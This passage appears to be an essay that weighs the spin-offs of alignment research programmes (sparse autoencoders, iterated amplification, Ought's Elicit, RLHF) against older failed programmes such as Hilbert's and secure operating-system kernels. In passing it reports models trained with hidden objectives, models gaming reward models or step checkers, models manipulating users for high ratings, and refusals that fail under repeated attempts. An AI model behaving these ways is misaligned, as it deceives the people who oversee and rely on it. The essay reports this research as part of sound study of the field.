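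In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, written in 2025 after he left ARC, Matolcsi argued that its plan would probably fail but saw a decent chance that "some neat empirical technique will fall out of the research". He didn't specify what kind of technique he expected, but he gave the sparse autoencoder as an example of a by-product of research into the inner workings of networks.

He didn't think the hope of useful by-products was a good reason to pursue a plan that is very unlikely to succeed, and he called such work somewhat useful but suboptimal. He said ARC's staff usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20% chance of success and would have done something else with their careers if they had shared his pessimism. He wanted outsiders to judge ARC's results by the ordinary standards of interpretability research, without penalizing ARC for having aimed higher.

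An ARC researcher replied that the best case for the agenda lay between the grand plan and lucky by-products. The researcher argued that a formal theory of approximate explanations that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something, and that anomaly detection was mainly a way to test it. Matolcsi answered that such a theory would still have to separate facts that need an explanation from brute facts about the world. For example, a model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and its weights contain no deeper reason. The researcher largely agreed that no realistic application to alignment could avoid this problem.

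### How a sparse autoencoder works

Matolcsi's example, the sparse autoencoder, is a finished tool, so other people have been able to test it thoroughly. It comes from *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what the parts of a neural network compute. At each layer, a model such as Llama 3.1 8B represents a token with 4,096 numbers. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so researchers can't simply read the numbers one by one, as they had hoped. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the 4,096 numbers as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once.

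Suppose the list has 100,000 features and the autoencoder may use 50 of them for each token. If x is the original set of numbers, the autoencoder computes

f = Top50(E(x − b)), then x̂ = Df + b.

The matrix E gives every feature a score, and Top50 keeps the 50 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The matrix D gives each feature a direction in the space of the original 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder scales the 50 active directions by their scores and adds them up to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. The offset b is the same for every input. Training adjusts E, D and b over a very large amount of text to minimise the squared difference between x and x̂. Some versions penalise active features during training instead of fixing their number.

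Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. After training, researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what they have in common. One feature might respond to legal language and another to insults. The result looks like a dictionary of the model's concepts, but there is no known list of those concepts to check it against. Researchers therefore started to ask whether autoencoders did better than simpler tools on practical tasks.

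EleutherAI had tried this with Alice and Bob. One of its detectors counted the active features that had never been active in the trusted cases. It scored 0.737 on Llama, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across subjects and layers, so the autoencoder made almost exactly the same distinctions with much more computation.

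### Losing to linear probes

The simpler method is usually a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To build a detector for insults, a researcher collects texts with and without insults, records the model's activations and fits the weights. This takes a few hundred labelled examples and very little computing power.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoders with simpler methods in conditions where a ready-made dictionary of concepts should help most: scarce examples, one class much larger than the other, some wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a researcher's set of methods brought no consistent improvement. They also looked promising for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality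 data, but simple methods without autoencoders achieved similar results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, two of whose members co-wrote that paper, published its own comparison in March 2025. It tested how well classifiers detected harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds. A classifier that used the single best autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

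DeepMind's team suspected that its autoencoders had seen too little conversation, so it trained new ones on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Probes fitted to the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than probes fitted to the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder lost information the task needed. The team then made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, while keeping them as one tool among others, because it thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

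Probes are a demanding baseline because they learn from labelled examples of exactly what the user wants to find. They are also the right baseline for a company that wants to block harmful requests, since it can easily collect examples. Researchers can learn more by also adding weaker baselines. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares probes on the full activations with probes on 20 active features chosen at random. If random features do nearly as well as carefully chosen ones, the classifier's success is little evidence that the autoencoder has found meaningful concepts.

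### Where autoencoders still helped

A probe can only find what its user already knows to look for. Autoencoders have been more useful to people who don't know what is wrong with a model. In another experiment from March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among their tools. The team that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment does not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

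OpenAI's researchers used sparse autoencoders that summer to study why a model trained to give bad advice in one area starts to behave badly in general. They compared feature activity before and after the training and found a feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. A probe would have been little help at the start, because nobody knew a character was involved. Once they did know, a probe might have tracked it with less compute.

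This gives autoencoders a narrower role than their inventors hoped. They can suggest hypotheses, which other methods have to test. Training an autoencoder is also easier to justify when it can be used for hundreds of questions about the same model, whereas a probe needs new labels for each new question.

### A missing detector and a working autoencoder

ARC's detector has almost no standalone value because there is nothing to reuse. EleutherAI's experiments left more to reuse. Their code is public, although the group warned that it might be hard to use, and anyone can train a model on the Alice and Bob questions to test a new detector. These questions don't depend on ARC's theory, but they exist largely because of alignment funding. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for Johnston's and Belrose's part in the 2025 study.

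Sparse autoencoders are finished and have plenty of outside users, but they detect known concepts no better than the baseline, or worse, so even a high counterfactual share would not make that use valuable. They have a real but hard-to-measure advantage for exploring a model. The counterfactual share for that use is probably substantial, because researchers worried about AI risk did much of the work of applying autoencoders to large language models. It is still well below 100%, because neuroscientists developed the underlying mathematics in the 1990s, and a group that included Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI catastrophe, had already used a close relative of the method on a language model in 2021.

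## Iterated amplification: decomposed tasks, a research assistant and human-feedback training

Before he founded ARC in 2021, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on *iterated amplification*, an earlier plan that left far more usable pieces behind than ARC's anomaly detector. It is a way of training AI systems for tasks that no person can do or judge alone, such as setting economic policy or defending a large computer network. Developers usually train a model on correct examples or on scores for its attempts, and nobody can reliably supply either for these tasks. If developers use an easier measure instead, such as user satisfaction, the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings, as *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) warns.

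### How the cycle works

Suppose a city wants to compare two designs for a transit system. A person asks one copy of an AI model to compare the costs, another to compare how useful the routes would be, and a third to look for risks. The person weighs their answers and writes a conclusion. Developers then train the model to give that conclusion directly from the original question. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model, gets better help and writes a better conclusion for the model to learn from.

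At the start the model's answers are random, so the person effectively works alone. The model first learns to answer questions that a person can answer unaided, then questions that a person can answer with the help of the model trained so far, and so on. If every question splits into five and the splitting goes ten levels deep, one answer depends on nearly ten million simple questions at the bottom. The finished model should give roughly the answer that a team working through all those questions would have reached, without splitting the question.

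To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the person's part of the work, choosing the subquestions and combining the answers. They tested the method on five puzzles. In one, the model was given a way of shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after, say, 40 identical shuffles. The helpers could split this into finding where the item is after 20 shuffles, and then where an item in that position goes after another 20.

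The models learned these puzzles almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program replaced the person in every puzzle, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

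### What had to hold

Iterated amplification required, above all, that hard thinking could be broken into small steps that a person could do and check with the help available. Christiano and colleagues thought this likely because each round needs only a small improvement. The model can still learn from a team of ten copies that does only 10% better than one copy, and human organisations often do much better than individuals. But the gains have to continue round after round until the model can do the task that developers care about. Teamwork may stop helping with some problems long before then, because somebody has to understand the whole problem at once.

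Errors also had to stay under control. Suppose the simplest answers are right 99% of the time, each question needs five subanswers, and a single wrong one spoils the result. Then 95% of answers are right after one level of splitting, 78% after two, and 28% after three. A careful person can catch some mistakes, and in the puzzles the program returned a question mark when subanswers contradicted each other, but contradictions are rarely so easy to spot in real questions.

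The training step had to preserve the person's intentions as well as their answers. The model learns only from the final answers, so it may reach them by a completely different method. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, since splitting a problem is often an inefficient way to solve it. But people can check every small step of the split-up problem and still produce a model whose own reasoning nobody has checked. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds regular oversight, in which the person and the AI helpers examine the model as training changes it. This requires better ways of looking inside models than researchers have today.

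Finally, the method had to produce models as capable as those from ordinary training, or developers would have little reason to use it. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the plan for general readers, lists this among the plan's hopes. It adds that any hand-coded parts of the system, such as search, must also preserve alignment.

### Ought's experiments with people

Researchers could use people alone to test whether hard thinking splits into small steps. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, worked on this and called the idea *factored cognition*. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* records a grant of $525,000. Open Philanthropy expected Ought to start with prototypes for splitting up deliberation and to move towards applications later, depending on the results.

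Ought (2020) describes an experiment in which an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotations from the review, even when the claim was false. Another expert added quotations that undermined each step.

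Each judge saw only one step of the argument, never the review itself, and estimated how likely the claim was given the evidence shown. Ought accepted a main claim only if the judges accepted every step beneath it.

Ought tested three sizes of argument: the bare claim, the claim with quotations, and the claim with subclaims and quotations. The largest arguments averaged about four steps. Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance, so the claims were not obviously true or false by themselves.

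| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought picked the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. It did so separately for each argument size, looking for the rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping false ones rare. The 100% in the first row comes from only two accepted claims. Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time. With another reasonable rule, Ought accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones when using the largest arguments, for 21 mistakes out of 49.

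Performance depended so much on the rule because judges often disagreed widely about whether the same step was valid. They also tended to be too trusting, with average estimates usually above 50% even for false claims. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Other details in the review suggest that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but those details were spread over the whole review. Splitting the task removed that context, and no short quotation could make the meaning clear to somebody who hadn't read the review.

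Ought hoped to show that deeper arguments work better, and suggested that five levels should settle more claims than two. This is difficult under its rule that a claim fails if judges reject any step. With three subclaims under each claim, two-level arguments like those Ought tested have four steps, and five-level arguments have 121. If judges wrongly rejected just 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, they would reject 70% of true claims at five levels.

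### What became of the plan

Ought never reported a larger version of the experiment. Two and a half years later, it said in a public question session that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. The team had considered essays, exam questions, film reviews and forecasts. When an experiment failed, the team couldn't easily tell whether splitting up the work had failed or the task should have been simpler. Its findings "seemed brittle" and unlikely to hold up in real use. The experiments therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the assumption that the whole plan depends on.

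Language models were also too weak at the time. Christiano had expected decomposition to start giving interesting results with models about the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. In the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says he was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude", meaning the models had to be about 100 times larger.

Parts of the idea are now common, although no leading AI company is known to train its main models with the full cycle. Teams of AI agents divide up long jobs, as Claude's agents did for Fermat's Last Theorem, and some theorem provers split a theorem into smaller lemmas. *RLSR* (2025), which cites Christiano and colleagues, has models learn from rewards they assign themselves. It also cites LADDER, a 2025 method in which a model writes easier versions of a hard problem and practises on them.

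Many of these descendants are easier than the original problem because something outside the model can check the result. A proof checker can test each lemma, and a program can check the answer to a mathematical exercise. Christiano designed amplification for questions where no such check exists. People still working on that harder case mostly study *debate*, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges them. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate who is now at the UK's AI Security Institute, and two colleagues proposed a new version intended to stop a dishonest debater from winning by splitting a claim into subclaims that nobody can assess. Ought's judges had similar trouble with the film reviews.

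### Datasets and tools for splitting up work

Anyone can download Ought's complete dataset, including the judges' written explanations, and nothing in it depends on amplification working. But the dataset is small, it covers only one critic's film reviews, and its judges often disagree, so it has little use as training data. It was mainly valuable as a warning to people planning similar experiments. Ought deserves credit for that warning because nobody else seemed likely to collect the data.

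In 2022 Ought also released a tutorial and a tool called the Interactive Composition Explorer. It helps developers write programs that pass parts of a question to a language model, and lets them inspect each step. General toolkits for chaining calls to language models, such as LangChain, appeared at about the same time and became far more popular. Developers who want to split a task among several models now have many alternatives, and would have had them without Ought.

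Ought also stopped work on Ergo, a software library it had built for forecasting, after deciding that good forecasts depended mainly on good research and reasoning, and that better forecasting software would not help much. The code remained free for anyone to use. When a developer with an overlapping project asked about it in 2022, Ought offered a few hours of advice if a successor attracted at least five regular users.

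OpenAI came closer to testing amplification on a real task. In 2021 its researchers, including Christiano, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries until one remained. People could judge a summary of one passage without reading the book, the kind of help amplification is meant to give them. The results were mixed, and readers who knew the books gave the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, about the average score for human-written ones, only about 5% of the time. Within a few years models could take in an entire book at once, so developers no longer had to split books up to fit. Summarising in stages is still useful for collections too large for any model to read in one go, but it is an obvious approach that others would have tried.

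PRM800K is the best-known decomposition dataset from this line of work. OpenAI released it in 2023, and it contains about 800,000 human judgments on individual steps in a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. OpenAI trained one checker on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right, then had each choose the best of many attempted solutions. The checker trained on steps chose a correct solution for about 78% of the test problems, compared with about 72% for the other. This was a gain over a sensible baseline, but people can agree on whether a step in mathematics is valid far more often than Ought's judges agreed.

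Outside researchers did use PRM800K. In 2024, for example, Alibaba's Qwen team trained a checker on it to compare with other checkers. OpenAI had also set aside 500 problems for testing, which developers around the world adopted as a standard benchmark called MATH-500. This benchmark is probably the most widely used part of the project, although it contains no judgments on steps.

Other researchers soon labelled steps automatically and more cheaply by having a model finish a solution many times from a given point and counting how often it reached the right answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had tried rewarding individual steps when training its reasoning model R1, without success. It explained that, among other problems, steps are hard to judge at scale and a model may learn to exploit the checker. DeepSeek mainly rewarded correct final answers, which software can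 verify. Google DeepMind had already compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in school mathematics in 2022, so PRM800K probably brought forward research on step-level checkers by a year at most.

### Elicit

Ought's most successful product is Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. Elicit applied factored cognition to questions that people wanted answered. In 2022, Ought gave the example "Was this a double-blind study?" The software might first split this into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. For the participants, it would look for a placebo by finding the paragraphs that mention one and querying a language model about each. A user can check an answer about one paragraph in seconds.

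By then about 10,000 people used Elicit each month. In 2023 Ought turned it into a separate company. Ought (2023) says that an independent board approved the sale of its intellectual property. Christiano was one of the three board members. Most staff moved to the new company, which raised $9 million from investors. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little itself for the next few years, but it might resume its work if Elicit became profitable.

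Elicit has kept growing. It reported more than 200,000 monthly users when it announced the $9 million, and more than 400,000 in February 2025, when it announced another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. In October 2026, Elicit claimed in *AI for research & decision-making* that over 5 million researchers trust it, but that isn't a monthly count and can't be compared with the earlier figures. Elicit now searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes new features that let teams of researchers and AI agents work on shared projects.

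People in alignment criticized Elicit for having little to do with the problem Ought had set out to solve. One forum commenter noted that Ought had won early support for testing Christiano's ideas, then moved to a product that seemed useful but unrelated. One of Ought's founders replied that Elicit was a test of those ideas. If developers can build powerful AI from small steps that people understand, they may not need to train it end to end, on the final result alone. The founder also thought AI that helps with research and policy would leave people better prepared for more powerful AI.

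Ought set out the argument more fully in an account of its strategy. A *process-based* system follows steps that people understand and endorse, whereas an *outcome-based* system learns whatever produces good-looking results. In the 2022 question session, Ought argued that training on outcomes can't distinguish a model with the right intentions from one that fakes them until it is released. Ought wanted to show early that process-based systems could compete, because it was unclear which kind would prevail and it feared that a choice of outcome-based systems would be hard to reverse.

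Elicit showed that a process-based product can find customers, but there is little sign that this changed how AI companies train their models. DeepSeek's experience with R1 pointed toward training on outcomes instead. *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Elicit's founders, describes the leading models as more powerful but less transparent. The founders were still arguing for supervising the process.

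The hope that Elicit would favour careful research over dangerous uses of AI is harder to assess. In 2023 Elicit listed OpenAI among the organisations whose researchers used it, and its investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Ought aimed to make good reasoning easier for everybody, including people building more powerful AI.

As a component, Elicit does well on being finished and having outside users. It is less certain that it beats the baseline, because researchers can now use Google Scholar or a general chatbot that searches the web. The company says that Elicit is the most accurate AI product for scientific research and that users report saving up to 80% of their time on systematic reviews. In 2022 Ought said it would probably run a more formal evaluation at some point, perhaps a randomised trial. An independent trial against current chatbots would be far more informative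 than the number of users.

Somebody would have built a research assistant without Ought. The publisher Elsevier has one called LeapSpace, and *Elsevier Commits to Accelerate AI-Driven Science Across Europe* (2026) offers 1,000 free licences for it. Donors interested in AI safety had given Ought roughly $9 million by mid-2022, which let it start before language models worked well enough to attract much commercial interest. If that put Elicit two years ahead of its rivals, the counterfactual share of its value over ten years is probably below 20%, because few people used it in the early years. But donors also paid for a test of decomposition, which a rival publisher would have had no reason to run.

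### How training from human feedback works

Amplification's most influential component is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which became a standard way to turn language models into chatbots. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the model predicts that the chance of a person preferring A is

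1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If the reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model can score millions of answers, so people need to judge only a small fraction of them.

In the full plan, a person with AI helpers would compare the answers. Christiano and colleagues expected that for many important uses developers would have to learn a reward from this assisted person instead of copying the person's answers. RLHF is this method without the helpers. It works as long as people can judge the answers unaided, so developers could adopt it before the rest of the plan was finished.

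Christiano began working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI in 2017. He planned to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but later said this schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019 and used the method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later.

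### Whether it helped safety

Christiano defended the work in his post on the impact of RLHF. Before 2017, he says, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in the deeper problems with it. He argues that showing it worked made those problems worth studying, and that more ambitious plans, such as debate, use the same techniques. The book summaries support the last point, because OpenAI built them with reward models trained on human comparisons.

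Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion of investment in AI, much of it by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. Christiano at first thought the $10 billion estimate was unreasonable. After Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, about $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5%.

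They still disagreed about what the money did. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would arrive one to four weeks later. He guessed a few days for his own work on RLHF and early language models. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks for ChatGPT. He thought the extra money went more directly into building such AI than most AI investment does, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Both men presented their figures as guesses.

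Much of the dispute is about what to compare RLHF with. Christiano thought OpenAI could have achieved a very similar effect by *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate examples of good conversations. Several commenters disagreed. One had found an older OpenAI model, trained without full RLHF, clearly worse at conversation than ChatGPT. But that model had also learned from answers that people rated highly, and another commenter pointed out that the two models might have started from different training data. Habryka also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose erratic behaviour had embarrassed the company in early 2023. He thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on someone else's guess. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF.

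The dispute over whether others would have done it is similar. Christiano said that the team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, so he was poor evidence of what a purely commercial developer would have done. He added that when ChatGPT appeared, the only other lab he knew of with a working RLHF process was Anthropic, which many former OpenAI staff had joined. Christiano and colleagues cite work by other researchers on learning from human feedback dating back to 2009, so the basic idea did not depend on alignment. Alignment researchers made the difference by applying it to large language models.

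One commenter concluded that Christiano's work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", which is how he thinks most science has its effect. If RLHF for chatbots would otherwise have come a year later and developers use it steadily for ten years, the counterfactual share is 10%. That share applies equally to the useful chatbots and to any harm from faster AI progress, so a low share makes the effect smaller but doesn't make a harmful effect good.

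Chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follow instructions better and refuse many harmful requests, although estimates of rare failures show that some of those refusals fail when somebody asks 10,000 times. RLHF also rewards answers that look good to people even when they aren't good, which is the problem amplification was meant to solve. Critics say that RLHF hides such problems. Christiano replies that developers would have found other superficial fixes, and that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study these problems.

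He takes more seriously the objection that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF did not work well with models as small as GPT-3. Commercial developers could use RLHF as soon as it worked, but the safety research that was supposed to justify it had to wait for much larger models.

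## Three older programmes that failed as a whole

RLHF for language models is less than ten years old, so it is too early to tell what it or alignment's other by-products will be worth in the long run. Three older programmes have longer records. Each needed several parts to succeed together, and each missed its main goal decades ago.

### Hilbert's programme

Around 1900, mathematicians found contradictions in the new theory of infinite sets. Bertrand Russell, for example, asked whether the set of all sets that do not contain themselves contains itself, and either answer implies the opposite. David Hilbert wanted to keep infinite sets and prove that using them would not lead to contradictions. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (Zach, 2005) describes the plan he proposed in 1921 to settle such questions "once and for all". Mathematicians would write classical mathematics as a formal system,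 with fixed axioms and rules. They would then prove the system *consistent*, meaning free of contradictions. The proof would use only *finitary* reasoning, which deals with finite strings of symbols and which even a sceptic about infinity would accept.

Hilbert also wanted the system to be complete, so that it could settle every mathematical question, and he wanted a *decision procedure*, a mechanical method for telling whether a statement follows from the axioms.

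Consistency is easy to prove for the logic of "not" and "if … then". Each basic sentence is either true or false, and fixed rules determine whether each compound sentence is true. Checking a few cases shows that every axiom is true whichever basic sentences are true, and that the one rule of inference derives only true sentences from true ones. Every line of every proof is therefore true, so no proof can end in a contradiction.

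Arithmetic is harder because its statements cover infinitely many numbers. Hilbert's method was *epsilon substitution*. If a proof states that some number is greater than 5, Hilbert replaced this with the statement that a placeholder is greater than 5, where the placeholder stands for such a number if there is one. A proof contains only finitely many placeholders, so a mathematician can try to find values for them, starting with 0 for each. If the proof goes from "7 is greater than 5" to "the placeholder is greater than 5", the value 0 makes that step false, and the mathematician changes it to 7. Once every step is right, the proof contains only true statements about particular numbers, so it cannot end in 0 = 1.

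Changing one placeholder can spoil a step that was already right, so the method still needs a proof that the corrections always end. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, explains that the infinite returns here "through a back door". The proofs that the process stops for ordinary arithmetic use induction along an infinite ordering longer than that of the whole numbers, which goes beyond the finitary reasoning Hilbert wanted.

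### How Gödel, Church and Turing blocked it

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that better technique would not help. He coded formulas and proofs as numbers, which turned statements about proofs into statements of arithmetic. He then constructed a sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If there were a proof of G, G would be false, and the system would also contain a proof of the negation of G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, so G is true but the system cannot settle it.

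The system is also strong enough to formalize this reasoning. If it could prove its own consistency, it could also prove G, so it cannot do so if it is consistent. Finitary reasoning appears to be only a part of ordinary arithmetic, so if arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, finitary reasoning cannot prove it either.

Hilbert's goals were also closely linked. If a consistent system settled every question, a machine could decide any statement by listing all possible proofs in order of length until it reached a proof of the statement or of its negation. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no such decision procedure exists, even for pure logic.

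Church and Turing first had to define a mechanical procedure. Turing defined it as anything that can be done by an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A modern version of the argument supposes that one program could always tell whether another will eventually stop. Someone could then write a second program that takes a program's text, uses the first program to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop only if it did not stop, so the first program cannot exist. Logic can express the statement that a given program stops, so a decision procedure for logic could tell whether any program stops, and therefore cannot exist either.

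Scholars still dispute how completely this ended Hilbert's programme. Mackereth (2024), in *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Dialectica Translation*, calls the idea that it was decisively refuted in 1931 a "popular narrative", since Hilbert's school worked on consistency proofs for decades afterwards and Gödel himself published a modified version of the programme in 1958. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel*, the philosopher Michael Detlefsen questions one of the technical conditions that the argument about consistency relies on. The original programme, with a single complete system and a decision procedure, did fail, but these are reasons to say that a weaker one survived.

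### What mathematicians and programmers took from it

The negative results turned out to be among the most useful parts. The theory of what computers can never do came directly from Hilbert's question, and engineers had no reason to prove such limits. The hardware seems to owe less to logic. The first computers that stored their programs in memory ran in 1948, and the engineers who had built the wartime calculator ENIAC seem to have arrived at stored programs for practical reasons, and would have done so without any work in logic. On another reading, these computers came from Turing's paper, which 12 years earlier had described a universal machine that could imitate any other machine by reading a description of it. On that reading, the idea passed partly through John von Neumann, who had worked on Hilbert's programme in the 1920s and wrote an influential design for a stored-program computer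 in 1945.

Church's contribution came from another failed project. In the early 1930s he proposed a foundation for all of logic, and two of his students proved it inconsistent. He kept the part that dealt with functions, the lambda calculus, and used it in 1936 to answer Hilbert's question. John McCarthy borrowed Church's notation for the programming language Lisp, which he published in 1960.

Gerhard Gentzen, who worked in Hilbert's tradition, wanted a form of logic that would make consistency proofs easier. Zach (2007), in the handbook version of *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, credits this aim with producing natural deduction and the sequent calculus, two ways of writing proofs that logicians still use. Some 35 years later, programmers began building proof checkers on related rules. The Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even follows Gentzen's pattern. It assumes that each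 even number is twice some number, calls those numbers m and n, and gives m + n as the number whose double is the sum.

Formal languages have more mixed origins. Hilbert treated a proof as a string of symbols that people transform by rules. Emil Post studied such rules in general, Noam Chomsky applied similar ones to grammar in the 1950s, and the designers of the programming language ALGOL 60 defined its syntax with a grammar of this kind. But Post had started from Russell and Whitehead's system of logic, so formal languages come only partly from Hilbert's programme.

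Proof theorists also salvaged part of the original aim. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, reports that most of classical analysis, the theory behind calculus, can be developed in systems that prove nothing about whole numbers that ordinary arithmetic can't prove. Anyone who trusts arithmetic can therefore trust those systems. This is a gain for philosophers, but working mathematicians rarely ask for such assurance. Epsilon substitution, the main technique Hilbert's group developed, has stayed within proof theory, although some proof checkers use the epsilon symbol.

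It is unusually hard to judge how much computability theory depended on Hilbert's programme. Church and Turing reached the same result within months of each other, so neither was indispensable. But both were answering a question that Hilbert had posed precisely enough for someone to prove that the answer was no, and without that question the theory might have taken much longer to appear.

### The secure operating system effort

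In the 1960s the US military began using computers that served many users at once, but users with different security clearances could not safely share them. In 1972 a panel told the Air Force that the resulting inefficiency cost $100 million a year (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). Every team the government sent to break into an existing system succeeded.

The panel proposed putting everything that mattered for security into a small *security kernel*, which experts could verify. The plan needed a mathematical definition of security, a kernel simple enough to analyse, tools that could handle the proofs, an agency to certify the results, and enough buyers to make the product worth selling.

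David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organisation Mitre wrote the definition that became standard. Under it, a user may not read files above their clearance. A program with access to secret files may not write to less secret ones, because a malicious program could otherwise copy the secrets somewhere its author could read them.

Real computers did not fit these rules well. A program that manages printing for users at every level has to break the rule against writing down, so designers had to exempt it and verify it separately. Programs could also leak information through *covert channels*. For example, a computer might stop anyone changing a file while another program is reading it. A top-secret program can then send a signal by opening an unclassified file or leaving it alone, and an uncleared program that tries to change the file receives one bit each time. In 1976 three computer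 scientists used Turing's result to show that no algorithm can certify every system of access rules.

The definition of security was also open to criticism. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest security level. He claimed that Bell and LaPadula's main theorem would still hold for it. Researchers disagree about whether this refutes their model, but a buyer would probably not consider System Z secure.

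### From provable security to a cancelled kernel

SRI International, a research institute in California, started designing its Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973 and wrote a 400-page specification. By 1980 SRI's team had proved only some of the properties it wanted and was suggesting that the name might stand for "potentially secure operating system". Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40% of a kernel and never finished the rest. The military network Autodin II, which was meant to use a verified kernel, was the subject of a court dispute over what "formal specification" meant, and the Department of Defense cancelled it in 1982.

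The department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, the "Orange Book", appeared in final form in 1985. Its top rating, A1, required a proof that the system's detailed specification met the definition of security, but no proof that the code met the specification. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had written one of the leading proof tools, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, who had led work on PSOS, thought this requirement was sensible, because code changed faster than anyone could verify it and proofs about code were worthless if the specification was wrong.

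The labour needed to prove code explains the compromise. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate that a specialist could verify two to six lines per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, verifying the almost 50,000 executable statements in the kernel that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) was developing for its VAX computers would have taken about 38 to 114 person-years.

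DEC began planning the kernel in 1981 and had a version in full field tests by late 1989. Its developers were confident that it could earn an A1 rating, although they never completed the top-level formal specification. Steven Lipner, the manager in charge, then cancelled it because he expected too few sales. Export controls would have blocked sales to some customers, the intended hardware was ageing, and most buyers had moved from shared computers to workstations. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, had sold fewer than 30 copies. Honeywell's marketing staff later estimated that the market for an A1 system was at most 5% larger than the market for one with the next rating down.

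### Which proof tools survived

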